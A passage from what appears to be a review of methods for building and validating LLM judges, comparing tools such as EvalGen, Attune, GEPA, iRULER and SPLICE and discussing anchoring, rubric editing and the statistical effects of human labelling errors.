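Other features of the test favoured EvalGen. The team had graded every output before writing EvalGen's criteria, so it knew what usually went wrong, as a developer starting out would not. The two systems also used different kinds of check. To catch negative remarks about a product, SPADE produced a Python function that searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". EvalGen used a language model to judge whether the description was positive throughout, which is plainly better. Some of the gain in coverage may therefore come from the type of check and not from the human choice of criteria.

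All seven criteria the team chose for EvalGen restate instructions in the two prompts, such as the word limit and the ban on links. The team contributed mostly by leaving checks out. For example, SPADE had added a check for neutral tone on the medical task and had split the test for the six required fields into more pieces than necessary. Leaving out such checks means there are fewer to maintain, but it did not improve accuracy on the medical task.

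The comparison also relies on one reported result per method and task. If the two sets of checks had been tested on separate samples of this size, the 95% interval for the difference in coverage on the products would be about 6 to 43 points.

### Giving two systems the same feedback

Chopra and colleagues tried to give Attune and an optimizer, GEPA, identical information. GEPA starts from a scoring prompt, has a language model reflect on the records that the prompt scored wrongly, and proposes better prompts. The tasks were to score the injuries of 86 patients (1 to 4), the persuasiveness of 500 student essays (1 to 6), and the relevance of 500 products to a search for an upholstered bed (0 to 2). Experts had already scored all the records.

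Each system was tested under four conditions. In the first, it had only a short description of the task. In the others, it also received one correctly scored example for each score, the true distribution of scores, or the written scoring rules that came with the dataset. The table gives the share of records to which the system gave exactly the expert score.

| Task | System | Task description only | Examples | Distribution | Rules |
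|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | GEPA | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Triage | Attune | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Essays | GEPA | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Essays | Attune | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Product search | GEPA | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Product search | Attune | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Attune is ahead in every column, including the first, where nobody had steered anything. That initial lead comes from the way Attune scores, by comparing records with one another instead of scoring each alone. To isolate the effect of steering, one can subtract each system's starting accuracy. Averaged over the three tasks, in percentage points, the results are:

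| Feedback | GEPA's gain | Attune's gain | Attune's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10.7 |
| Examples | 9.7 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| Distribution | 13.3 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| Rules | 24.3 | 24.0 | 10.3 |

On average, examples and rules helped the optimizer as much as they helped Attune, but the effects differed between tasks. With the rules, Attune's lead over GEPA shrank from 24 points to 8 on triage but grew from 6 to 17 on the essays. Attune also had less room to improve on triage, where it started at 60%. Still, the experiment is much better evidence for scoring by comparison than for steering by hand.

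Written rules helped more than examples did on every task and with both systems, and the triage task shows why. Its description asked only for severity, with 4 as the most severe. In the official rules, a 4 means the patient is unlikely to survive, and a 3 means the patient needs attention within an hour to survive. Given four examples, GEPA wrote a prompt that defined 4 as life-threatening or in need of immediate intervention, which is closer to the official 3. Four examples fit several definitions, but a person who knows the rule can correct the prompt with one sentence.

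The comparison was not quite equal in the rules condition, however. GEPA received the official wording, whereas researchers who knew Attune well translated that wording by hand into Attune's own criteria. For instance, they changed "unlikely to survive" to "unresponsive". GEPA got no equivalent help, but it did have 25 held-out records for choosing between prompts.

The researchers also pinned the examples in Attune, which forced the system to give those records the correct score. The paper does not mention excluding them from the accuracy calculation. If they were included, four of the 86 triage records were guaranteed to be correct. Attune already scored 60% of the records correctly, so pinning four typical records would fix one or two errors and raise accuracy by about 2 points, compared with a total gain from examples of 3 points. Pinning matters little on the essays, because six pinned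 records out of 500 can account for at most 1.2 points of a 25-point gain.

The essay figures need caution for a different reason, because about 52% of the essays had an expert score of 4 and a judge that gave every essay a 4 would be right that often. GEPA never reached that accuracy, and Attune reached it only with the score distribution or the rules. Assigning scores at random in the correct proportions would be right about 36% of the time, twice Attune's starting accuracy. Much of the gain from the distribution therefore did not require judging individual essays any better. Real users also seldom know the true distribution in advance.

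Attune's head start also takes a lot of computation. It aims to compare a quarter of all possible pairs, which is about 31,000 comparisons for 500 records, while GEPA's budget for the same records was 5,000 scoring calls. The scores also depend on the model that makes the comparisons. When Chopra and colleagues repeated the scoring with four models on samples of up to 100 records, the average kappa between models was 0.48 for product search, 0.41 for triage and only 0.18 for the essays.

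Because the feedback came from the expert scores, it was always correct and took no time. A real user would change their mind and sometimes drag a record to the wrong score, which Attune would then have to follow. An optimizer might average out a few such errors, but the experiment did not test this.

### Real users and better rubrics

The largest experiments with real users test different kinds of help. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for writing rubrics and using them to revise texts. A language model scores a piece of writing against the user's rubric. The user can then ask why it gave a certain level, why it did not give a higher one, and how to change the text to reach the higher level. The tool treats the rubric in the same way, scoring it against a "rubric of rubrics" with three criteria: whether it covers the task, has distinct levels and uses descriptive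 language.

In the rubric experiment, 36 people, nearly all of them students, each wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for student speeches. The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of 12. One group saw an overall score and a general comment on their drafts, another saw scores on each of the three criteria, and the third used the full iRULER tool. The first two groups could ask a chatbot for suggestions.

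| Final rubric score (0–100) | Comment only | Criterion scores | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scoring without the rubric of rubrics | 76.8 | 77.4 | 83.1 |
| Model scoring with the rubric of rubrics | 78.4 | 79.7 | 86.3 |

The overall differences in favour of iRULER were statistically significant, but the differences on individual criteria were not. The effect was modest, with iRULER users finishing 6.6 points ahead of the group that saw only criterion scores. If the three criteria carry equal weight, that is less than the 8.3 points gained by moving up one of the four levels on one criterion. iRULER users were no faster and needed no fewer attempts. They rated the feedback as more helpful than the scores-only group did (2.3 against 1.1, on a scale from −3 to 3) but did not report significantly more control.

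These scores are weak evidence of how well a judge would work with the rubrics. iRULER users could see the rubric of rubrics, get advice on how to satisfy it, and replace their draft with a version written by a model. A model then scored the result, in one case against that same rubric of rubrics. The iRULER group also did better when the model scored without it, so they were not only learning to satisfy it. But models may give higher scores to rubrics written by models. Nobody tested the finished rubrics by having a judge apply them to new advertisements or speeches and comparing its verdicts with human ones.

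The evidence on revising essays is firmer. In that experiment, 48 students revised two essays each with one of the same three kinds of help. Scored against a fixed rubric, essays improved by 30.8 points with iRULER, 23.8 with criterion scores and 16.2 with a general comment. The difference between iRULER and criterion scores was not significant on this measure, but it was when a model scored the essays without the rubric. Two English tutors graded 96 of the essays, and their total scores agreed well with the model's rubric scores (0.88 on a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones). The model's scores are therefore a reasonable stand-in for expert opinion here, although the students were improving essays rather than judges.

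Bai and colleagues also had six people write a rubric, apply it to a text and then revise it, which they did 1.9 times on average before they were satisfied. Applying the rubric exposed problems that had been hard to notice by reading it. One participant noticed that the "organization" criterion also covered grammar and narrowed it to structure. Another found it exhausting to evaluate the writing of the rubric and the essay at the same time. The experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the extra rounds helped.

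### Rewriting a rubric without labels

The alternative to human refinement that takes the least effort is to use disagreement among several judges to find unclear parts of a rubric. If five models interpret a clause differently, the clause may be ambiguous, and a sixth model call might fix it. Han and Kim (2026) tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment*, using no human labels for the edits.

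The researchers first had Claude Opus 5.5 split each rubric into small yes-or-no clauses. Five judges from three companies applied the clauses to a development set, and the researchers counted how often pairs of judges disagreed on each clause. Opus then rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to five per rubric and never more than half of the rubric's clauses. Where possible, it added examples on which all the judges had agreed. Almost any edit that adds examples might make judges agree more, so as a control, Opus also rewrote the same number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

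The researchers fixed their hypotheses and tests in a version-controlled protocol before the evaluation, though not in an external registry. They compared the original and rewritten rubrics on three datasets with human ratings: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and general conversations (USR). They measured agreement among judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but works for more than two raters.

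| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges (95% interval) | Change in agreement with humans (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On the summaries, the judges clearly agreed more with one another after the rewrite. Rewriting random clauses had almost no such effect, so the method did find the clauses that the judges read differently. But the judges did not agree more with the human experts. The apparent decline on HealthBench and the small rise in agreement among judges on USR were not significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

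On all three datasets, rewriting the random clauses led to slightly better agreement with humans than rewriting the disputed ones. The differences ranged from 0.007 to 0.022, and all three intervals included zero, though only barely on SummEval and USR. These results don't prove that settling disputes does harm, but they give no reason to think it helps.

A likely explanation is that an ambiguous clause has several clear readings, and the editing model has no information about which one the human raters meant. The same problem arose when two EvalGen participants disagreed about hashtags. A panel of judges could have settled on leaving "#Nike" out altogether or on removing only the symbol. Either rule would have produced perfect agreement but been wrong for one of the participants.

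The result has limits. Three of the five judges were Claude models, as was the editor. Only five of the 34 HealthBench criteria changed, and they applied to 15% of the test items, so even a real improvement would have been hard to detect. The intervals are also consistent with a small gain, up to about 0.02, in human agreement on the summaries.

Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find the unclear clauses in a rubric, then asking people how to resolve them. This would focus human time on those clauses, but it would miss any clause that all the judges misread in the same way. Han and Kim did not test this combination.

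### How much a few labels add

Search is a good setting for measuring the value of a few labels, because trained assessors have graded many documents by hand. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) used seven collections from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a search topic and the official grading guidelines, and asked it to write three short Python programs. Each program grades every document for that topic, and the document's final grade is the average of the three, rounded down.

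For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program searches for sentences that mention the founding together with a key year. A passage about the organisation that gives no founding date gets a low grade. The programs run without further model calls, so each topic costs between $0.17 and $0.49 regardless of how many documents it has.

In one version, Opus also receives a few documents with their human grades before it writes the programs. The table shows how agreement with the NIST assessors, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, changes with the number of graded documents per topic. For comparison, it includes Claude Sonnet 5.5, which judges the documents directly with the same grades in its prompt.

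| Collection | Programs: 0 | 16 | 64 | Sonnet: 0 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 | 0.613 | 0.756 | 0.785 | 0.559 | 0.626 | 0.709 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 0.483 | 0.649 | 0.724 | 0.496 | 0.531 | 0.638 |
| Deep Learning 2021 | 0.653 | 0.750 | 0.826 | 0.635 | 0.713 | 0.767 |
| Deep Learning 2022 | 0.549 | 0.702 | 0.734 | 0.542 | 0.591 | 0.647 |
| Deep Learning 2023 | 0.490 | 0.607 | 0.651 | 0.538 | 0.604 | 0.665 |
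| Robust04 | 0.392 | 0.424 | 0.505 | 0.482 | 0.473 | 0.491 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.508 | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.679 | 0.678 | 0.686 |

On the first three collections, 16 labels raised the programs' agreement by about 0.10 to 0.17, and more than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The next 48 labels usually added less than the first 16. The 64-label figures come from single runs, and repeated runs of the programs differed by up to 0.075, so the smaller changes in the table may be noise. Sonnet gained little or nothing from labels on Robust04 and TREC-COVID, where the documents are long and the topics have detailed descriptions.

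The 16 labels are for each topic. The first three collections have 142 topics in total, so their programs used about 2,300 labels. A company with a single type of output to judge would probably need fewer, but one whose judge covers many unrelated tasks may need a new set for each.

The labels were also unusually well chosen, with equal numbers from each grade, which was possible only because Agichtein and colleagues already knew the grades. When they instead used the three documents that a standard keyword search ranked highest, agreement changed by at most 0.03, and the intervals included zero. A practitioner would have to look for documents of each grade, which can take far more work than grading the final set. In the part of Robust04 used for testing, only 3.5% of the documents were relevant. The 16-label set for that collection needs about ten relevant documents, and finding them by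 grading at random would mean reading nearly 300. A sensible search would find them faster, but grading documents that end up unused would still count as human effort.

The researchers also tried four ways of correcting the programs after seeing their errors on labelled documents, but none improved agreement on other documents. People who refine a judge by fixing the mistakes they happen to notice risk the same result. When Opus had the labels from the start, it could use them to work out how the assessors distinguished between grades, which seems to have generalized much better than the later corrections.

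### Algorithms with more human data to learn from

Automation seems to work best where a team already has many human judgments. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained judges on 9,615 replies from shopping chatbots, which people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. Their method, soft prompt tuning, places 32 trainable vectors in front of the written prompt and adjusts them until the model's scores match the human ratings, while the model stays unchanged.

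Tuning improved agreement with the human ratings in all 12 combinations of four small models and three qualities. The best tuned model, Qwen 3.5 9B, beat two hosted GPT models on all three qualities. The reported gains are somewhat optimistic because, for each combination, the researchers tried two ways of starting training and reported whichever did better on the test set.

The untuned judges were also very weak, which made large gains easier. Llama 3.1 8B had partly reversed the toxicity scale, and its alpha was −0.54. Replacing the short rubric with the longer guideline that the human raters had used raised its alpha to 0.64 without any training. The same change raised Qwen 9B's alpha from −0.40 to 0.76. The longer guideline gave mixed results on bias and personalization. Before collecting thousands of labels, a team should therefore try giving the judge the same instructions it would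 give a person.

Three people rated each reply, so the training set contains 28,845 sets of ratings. At 30 seconds each, these would take 240 hours. A company that already has the ratings can use them with little extra work. If a company would have to collect them, soft prompt tuning saves only the time spent on editing. People also can't read the trained vectors, so a manager who disagrees with the judge can't correct it by editing a sentence.

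Learning a written rubric from comments that experts have already made avoids that drawback. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) starts with comments that reviewers attached to particular passages in drafts. A language model infers a rubric from them and uses it to predict the reviewer's comments on other passages. The model then compares its predictions with the real comments and revises the criteria it used. Reviewers do no extra work if they would have written the comments anyway.

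A model scored each prediction from 0 to 10 on whether it raised the same concern as the reference comment. Across nine tasks, the average was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first inferred rubric and 4.93 after refinement. Most of the gain came from writing the criteria down once, and repeated revision added little. Only two tasks, essays and research proposals, used naturally occurring comments. The score rose from 7.98 to 8.71 on essays and from 3.00 to 3.42 on research proposals, with considerable variation between runs on the proposals. For the other seven tasks, models generated the texts from benchmark prompts, and the comments came from existing rubrics, which should be easier for a rubric-learning method to recover. These scores do not show whether a judge using the learned rubrics would grade work as the experts do. Reviewers may also leave many faults without a comment, and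 a rubric learned from their comments would miss those faults too.

General prompt optimizers could reduce the editing further. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, divide a prompt into blocks and let the user freeze any block that must not change. A model criticises the remaining blocks and proposes edits, and the algorithm keeps the versions that do best on a validation set. It searches for the prompt $x$ with the highest value of

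$$F(x) - \lambda \max\left(0, \frac{\text{length of } x}{\text{length of the original}} - 1\right)$$

where $F(x)$ is the average score on the task and $\lambda$ sets the price of extra length. A prompt that grows by half pays a penalty of $0.5\lambda$. Because the best prompt so far stays in the running with its old score, the leading validation score can never fall. It can still be too optimistic, since the algorithm picks the highest of many noisy scores, so a team needs separate labels for the final test.

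SPLICE beat the strongest earlier method on four of seven public benchmarks and came within half a percentage point on the other three. Most test mathematics, science or reasoning. SST-5 is the closest to a judge's work, in which a model rates the sentiment of film-review sentences on a five-point scale. On SST-5, SPLICE's search scored 3.7 points higher than generating many prompts independently and keeping the best.

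In principle, freezing suits judges well. A company could fix the sentence "Fail any note that contains a customer's phone number" and let the algorithm improve the rest of the prompt. In a separate test, ordinary optimizers removed required clauses when this raised their score, whereas SPLICE cannot remove them. But Acharya and colleagues warn that new text elsewhere in the prompt can change how the model applies a frozen sentence, so a person would still have to check the fixed rule on real outputs.

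### An equal-time comparison

None of these studies gave real users and an optimizer the same amount of human time and then tested the resulting judges on labels that neither had used, so we don't yet know whether hands-on refinement or automated calibration produces better judges.

A fairly simple version of such a test would give each participant 40 minutes to build a judge by reading outputs, editing criteria and rerunning the judge. The participant would also have 40 minutes to supply material to an optimizer for a second task of similar difficulty, which is enough for 160 labels at 15 seconds each. Participants should be free to use some of that time to write rules, since rules helped GEPA far more than a few examples did. Half of the participants would use the optimizer first, and each task would be used with both methods across participants, so that neither practice nor an easier task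 favoured one method.

People change their criteria as they work, so test labels collected before the session might follow a standard that the participant has since dropped. It would be better for participants to grade new outputs at the end, without seeing either judge's verdicts, and for colleagues to grade some of the same outputs as a check. This final grading would not count towards the 40 minutes, but researchers should report it as time spent on validation.

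The test set would have to be larger than the handfuls of records that Attune's users graded. If two judges gave different pass/fail verdicts on 15% of outputs, researchers would need about 460 labelled outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy. They would also need enough participants to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the user's skill.

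## How the order and form of human review affect its quality

Reviewers who see a verdict before forming an opinion are prone to anchoring. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even when it carries no information. The usual explanation is that people start from the number and adjust too little. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores also make model judges less independent, so having a second model check the first one's verdicts does not easily solve the problem.

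Teams can arrange human review in three ways. In verify-and-correct, the judge gives a verdict and a person confirms or changes it. In independent labelling, a person grades outputs without seeing any verdict, and the team uses those grades to build or test the judge. In human-first review, a person decides what matters, and a model only rewords those decisions and applies them.

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues for human-first review. She objects to verify-and-correct because people under time pressure approve whatever the machine proposes, which she calls the rubber-stamp effect. If a team then calibrates the judge on those approvals, the judge's own errors become part of the standard. Dietz accepts that independent labelling prevents anchoring, but thinks it gives experts no help with a very hard task. Scoring a long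 answer with one number takes a lot of effort, and afterwards nobody can tell what the number stood for. Experts also get tired, miss details and change their criteria as they go.

She also worries about self-preference, which should matter less if a person has chosen the criteria and the model only has to check whether an answer contains a particular piece of information.

Much of the criticism of independent labelling applies only to single overall scores. A team could instead ask an expert ten yes-or-no questions about each answer without showing any verdict, which would make the labels easier to interpret and still prevent anchoring. The expert would still have to read every answer, however, which human-first review might avoid.

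### Nuggets

A nugget is one piece of information that a good answer should contain, or one that it should avoid. Search researchers have evaluated answers this way for two decades, but assessors used to match nuggets to answers by hand, which was expensive. In Dietz's prototype a model does the matching:

1. The expert reads answers from several systems, in random order and with the systems' names hidden. In Dietz's example, the expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and types the note "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity".
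2. The expert marks the nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. A model turns the highlight, the note and the task description into one question, here about how rising global demand for avocados has contributed to crime and law-enforcement problems in Mexico. The expert can edit the question.
4. The model searches the answers for matching passages and grades each match from 1 (on the topic only) to 5 (complete). If the question matches too much or too little, the expert rewords it.
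5. The model checks every answer for every nugget and ranks the systems. The expert can then change the weights, look at one nugget's effect on its own, and check whether a low-ranked system included something useful that the nuggets overlooked.

The main advantage of this order is that the expert commits to an opinion before seeing any model output. But the later steps leave some room for influence. In the example, "popularity" became "rising global demand", a small change that could affect what a strict matcher accepts. The expert also sees the model's matches before deciding whether the wording works, and may accept a bad match. In the last step, Dietz wants the expert to check that the ranking agrees with their informed view of the systems. If the expert adjusts the weights until it does, that agreement is not evidence that the ranking is right.

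Reading answers first also risks the overfitting that Szymanski and colleagues warned about, and an expert may not notice information that every answer leaves out. Dietz describes the tool but reports no user study, timings or accuracy figures, so the support for it comes from argument and other people's research into anchoring.

### Revising a model's draft

More data is available on the arrangement in which people verify and correct a model's draft. In *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo propose criteria for a task, which people approved, deleted, reworded or added to. The model then scored each output on each criterion and explained its scores, and people revised those in the same way. For comparison, five annotators scored the outputs on the same criteria without a draft to start from.

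One task used 200 long-form answers to questions from ELI5, a collection of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Three models and one person each wrote 50 of the answers. With the model's draft scores, agreement between annotators rose from 0.64 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, and the annotators changed 29% of those scores.

Unaided annotators' scores correlated 0.40 with one another on average. The model's own scores correlated 0.21 with theirs, and the revised scores 0.31, so revision closed about half the gap between the model and an ordinary human annotator. On a set of short stories, revision raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.43, closing most of the gap to the annotators' 0.45. Revision helped most on school mathematics problems, where the model had passed practically every solution, right or wrong. It raised the correlation with unaided ratings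 on those problems from about zero to 0.67.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model's biases did not significantly influence people, but some of their own counts make this less certain. Among drafts that conflicted with the majority of the unaided annotators, people challenged 26 of 47 on ELI5 but only 5 of 35 on the stories. The majority may have been wrong about some of the stories, since judging them is a matter of taste, but anchoring would produce the same pattern.

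The drafts may also have prevented some slips. In 22 ELI5 cases, a few unaided annotators disagreed with the majority. In 14 of those cases, everyone who worked from a draft agreed with the majority.

Annotators needed about six minutes per output, or 20 hours for all 200. Li and colleagues give no separate time for unaided scoring, so the experiment can't show whether the drafts saved any work.

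### Why agreement can rise

Agreement between reviewers can rise because the criteria have become clearer, or because the reviewers have all seen the same verdict from an automated judge. Suppose two reviewers each assess 80% of outputs correctly, and their errors are independent. On pass/fail verdicts they will agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). If both accept every verdict of an automated judge that is right 70% of the time, they will always agree but be less accurate than before. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, likewise criticize studies that measure the quality of machine-assisted labels by agreement alone.

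Agreement can still help find vague criteria. Han and Kim describe a method called CalibratedRubric, which removes rubric items that model judges apply inconsistently. Removing a vague item doesn't require anyone to guess what it meant, and the method raised agreement with human labels on one benchmark. Han and Kim's own attempt to rewrite disputed clauses did not raise agreement.

Reviewers may agree more because the criteria are clearer or because the judge's verdicts anchor them. To distinguish the two, researchers could randomly divide reviewers into four groups, with or without the new rubric and with or without the judge's verdicts. If the rubric is clearer, agreement should rise even among reviewers who see no verdicts. To test for anchoring, researchers could show some reviewers a correct verdict and others a wrong verdict on the same output. Anchored reviewers will lean towards the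 verdict they saw. The correct answers must come from people who saw neither verdict.

*Think Before You Accept* (2026) is an experiment on AI writing advice that uses planted errors. Students received eight suggestions for improving their proposals, four sound and four flawed, in mixed order. One flawed suggestion recommended an illogical interpretation of analytic results. The planted errors help distinguish students who evaluate the advice from those who accept all of it.

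### Experiments with machine suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) report a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled themes such as vaccine hesitancy or street violence in quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. Some worked unaided, while others saw a model's labels as text or already selected on the screen. Five people labelled each quote.

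The suggestions saved no time. On the New York quotes, unaided annotators took 54 seconds per annotation, while aided ones took between 66 and 91, depending on the format and the model. On the Boston quotes, unaided annotators took 72 seconds and aided ones took 84. The aided groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the difference. Aided annotators felt more confident on most measures. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group, so they were still reading.

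The annotators adopted many of the models' suggestions, enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues graded the models against these aided labels, the models' measured performance rose significantly. A team that validates a judge with labels made this way gives the judge credit for answers it supplied. The themes were subjective, however, so nobody can be certain that the aided labels were worse.

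Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports, a task with right answers. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had prepared the values themselves and planted errors in some of them. On the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value, people made the right decision about two-thirds of the time. Accepting every value would have scored 43%, and rejecting every value 57%.

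People caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a reporting rule, even though the rules were on the screen. Ten tables can contain only a few errors of each kind, so individual tables strongly affect these rates. Still, checking a judge's verdict against a rubric looks much more like applying a reporting rule than spotting a wrong digit.

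Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one. This extra work made them reject fewer values, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. If a judge is usually right, reluctance to object might even raise accuracy, while causing reviewers to miss more of the few errors they are meant to find. An interface that requires a reason only for disagreeing with the judge could create the same reluctance. Requiring a reason for agreeing too would remove this incentive to agree.

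People spent about as long on wrong values (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so the time they spent did not indicate whether they had noticed a problem. A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect. People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, though fewer than half of the participants had answered the attitude survey. Everyone was given suggestions, so the experiment measured how often people miss a machine's errors but not how many errors they would have made on their own.

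Assistance worked better in evaluating translations. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), a model marked possible errors in a translation, then a person corrected the marks and gave the final score. Time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, the quality of the annotations stayed the same, and the researchers found little automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The model marks errors liberally, so part of the drop in time per error may come from more marks per translation rather than from people finishing each translation sooner.

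Zouhar and colleagues' tool leaves the overall score to the person and helps mainly with the search for errors, which takes up much of an annotator's time. That may be why it did better than suggestions that people only had to accept. They also found that skipping translations the model rated as likely to be correct could cut the budget by almost another 25%, though nobody would then see any errors the model had missed in those translations.

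### Editing the rubric

People can also correct a rubric that a model has drafted and leave the verdicts to the judge. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google on patches, which are proposed fixes for software bugs. A patch can pass the test that exposed the bug and still be a bad fix.

Experts agreed surprisingly little about which patches were valid. Three of the researchers each wrote their own rubric for five bugs and judged 52 patches. Their Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, was 0.31. When two of them used the same rubric, their kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84. The three then agreed on a template and wrote shared rubrics. Three newcomers who used these rubrics had a kappa of 0.66.

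Nobody in this part of the study saw a machine verdict, so anchoring on verdicts can't explain the rise. But people who share a rubric can agree and still be wrong. When the same person judged the patches twice, once with their own rubric and once with a colleague's, the two sets of verdicts had a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49.

For the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the bug report and the known fix to draft a rubric for each of 50 bugs. One developer edited each draft and another confirmed the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, by a median of 14% of the text. Most edits removed something, such as a demand for minimal changes or a requirement that only the known fix could meet.

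With the edited rubrics, the judge's kappa with the human consensus on 115 patches rose from 0.38 to 0.57. The reported rates make it possible to work out how many patches the judge accepted:

| | Draft rubric | Edited rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Valid patches accepted (of 44) | 29 | 41 |
| Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | 19 | 22 |

Editing made the judge more lenient, as expected, because most edits deleted requirements. Overall, it accepted 12 more valid patches and 3 more invalid ones, even though Shi and colleagues credit the edits with stopping it from accepting invalid patches.

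The comparison also favours the edited rubrics, because the human raters used them to decide which patches were valid. The raters did not see the judge's verdicts, so they could not anchor on them, but a judge using the draft rubric was still graded against the edited one. Labels from experts who had seen neither version would be fairer, though experts without a shared rubric agreed so little that their labels would also make a poor standard. Decisions by the engineers who maintain the code might be the best available alternative.

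Reviewers added something to only 3 of the 50 drafts. The drafts may have been nearly complete, or people who start from a plausible list may not think of what is missing from it. Human-first review should prevent this kind of anchoring. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by deleting an important requirement from randomly chosen drafts and counting how often reviewers put it back.

Shi and colleagues did not time the editing. Their evaluation used each rubric on two or three patches, and labeling so few directly might well be quicker than editing a rubric. The saving should grow as each rubric is reused. In a larger batch, the judge applied the rubrics to 504 patches, about ten per bug.

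### When the human labels are wrong

Errors in human labels do more than add noise to a judge's results. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how they bias both the estimated quality of a system and the measured error rates of its judge. If a share $\theta$ of outputs is truly good, and reviewers accept a share $s_H$ of good outputs and a share $\alpha_H$ of bad ones, the share they accept overall is

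$$r = s_H\theta + \alpha_H(1-\theta)$$

If 800 of 1,000 outputs are good, and reviewers accept 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, they accept $760 + 60 = 820$ outputs. The system then appears to be 82% good instead of 80%, because the 40 good outputs they reject offset most of the 60 bad ones they accept.

These errors do not cancel out when a team uses the labels to measure a judge. Suppose the judge really passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. The table shows what the team would measure if reviewers made errors independently of the judge, and what it would measure if they made the same number of errors but copied them from the judge wherever possible.

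| | Truth | Independent errors | Copied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" outputs that the judge passes | 90% | 85% | 93% |
| "Bad" outputs that the judge passes | 20% | 36% | 0% |

With independent errors, 40 of the 180 outputs that reviewers rejected are actually good. The judge rightly passes most of these, but each correct pass is counted as an error. With copied errors, reviewers accept all 40 bad outputs that the judge passed, so the judge appears never to pass a bad output. This is an extreme case, but verify-and-correct pushes labels in that direction.

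The bias then carries over to other systems. To estimate a new system's quality, a team can take the share $q$ of its outputs that the judge passes and correct for the judge's measured pass rates on good and bad outputs, $s$ and $\alpha_v$:

$$\theta = \frac{q-\alpha_v}{s-\alpha_v}$$

If 60% of the new system's outputs are good and the judge behaves as before, it will pass 62% of them. Correcting that figure with the judge's true rates gives 60%. Using rates measured from labels with independent errors gives 54%, and using rates measured from labels with copied errors gives 67%. More labels of the same kind would make the team more confident in the wrong estimate without bringing it closer to 60%.

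A team that knows its reviewers' error rates can correct the human figure to $(0.82-0.30)/(0.95-0.30) = 0.80$. The correction multiplies the sampling variance of that figure by $1/0.65^2$, or about 2.4. To correct the judge's measured rates in the same way, Choi and colleagues must also assume that the reviewers' errors are independent of the judge's among outputs of the same true quality. That assumption is likely to fail when reviewers have seen the judge's verdict.

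If a team doesn't know its reviewers' error rates, it generally can't determine the true quality of the outputs from one label per output, however many outputs it labels. It needs repeated labels, or experts to decide a sample of cases, and the hours these take are part of the human effort the judge requires.

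## How many human labels a judge can save in theory

A team that evaluates an AI system usually wants to know what share of its outputs people would call good. Grading a random sample by hand gives an unbiased estimate. Adding a judge's scores can reduce the number of human labels needed, and a short formula gives the size of the reduction.

### Why judge scores alone mislead

Suppose a system has written 10,000 call notes, and people would call 80% of them good. As in the last section's example, the judge passes 90% of good notes and 20% of bad ones, so it passes about 76% overall. With so many verdicts, the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 75.2% to 76.8%, but it doesn't contain the true figure of 80%. Judging more notes would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. If people graded 200 random notes instead, the interval would extend about 5.5 points on either side of their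 estimate, but an interval built this way contains the true figure about 95% of the time.

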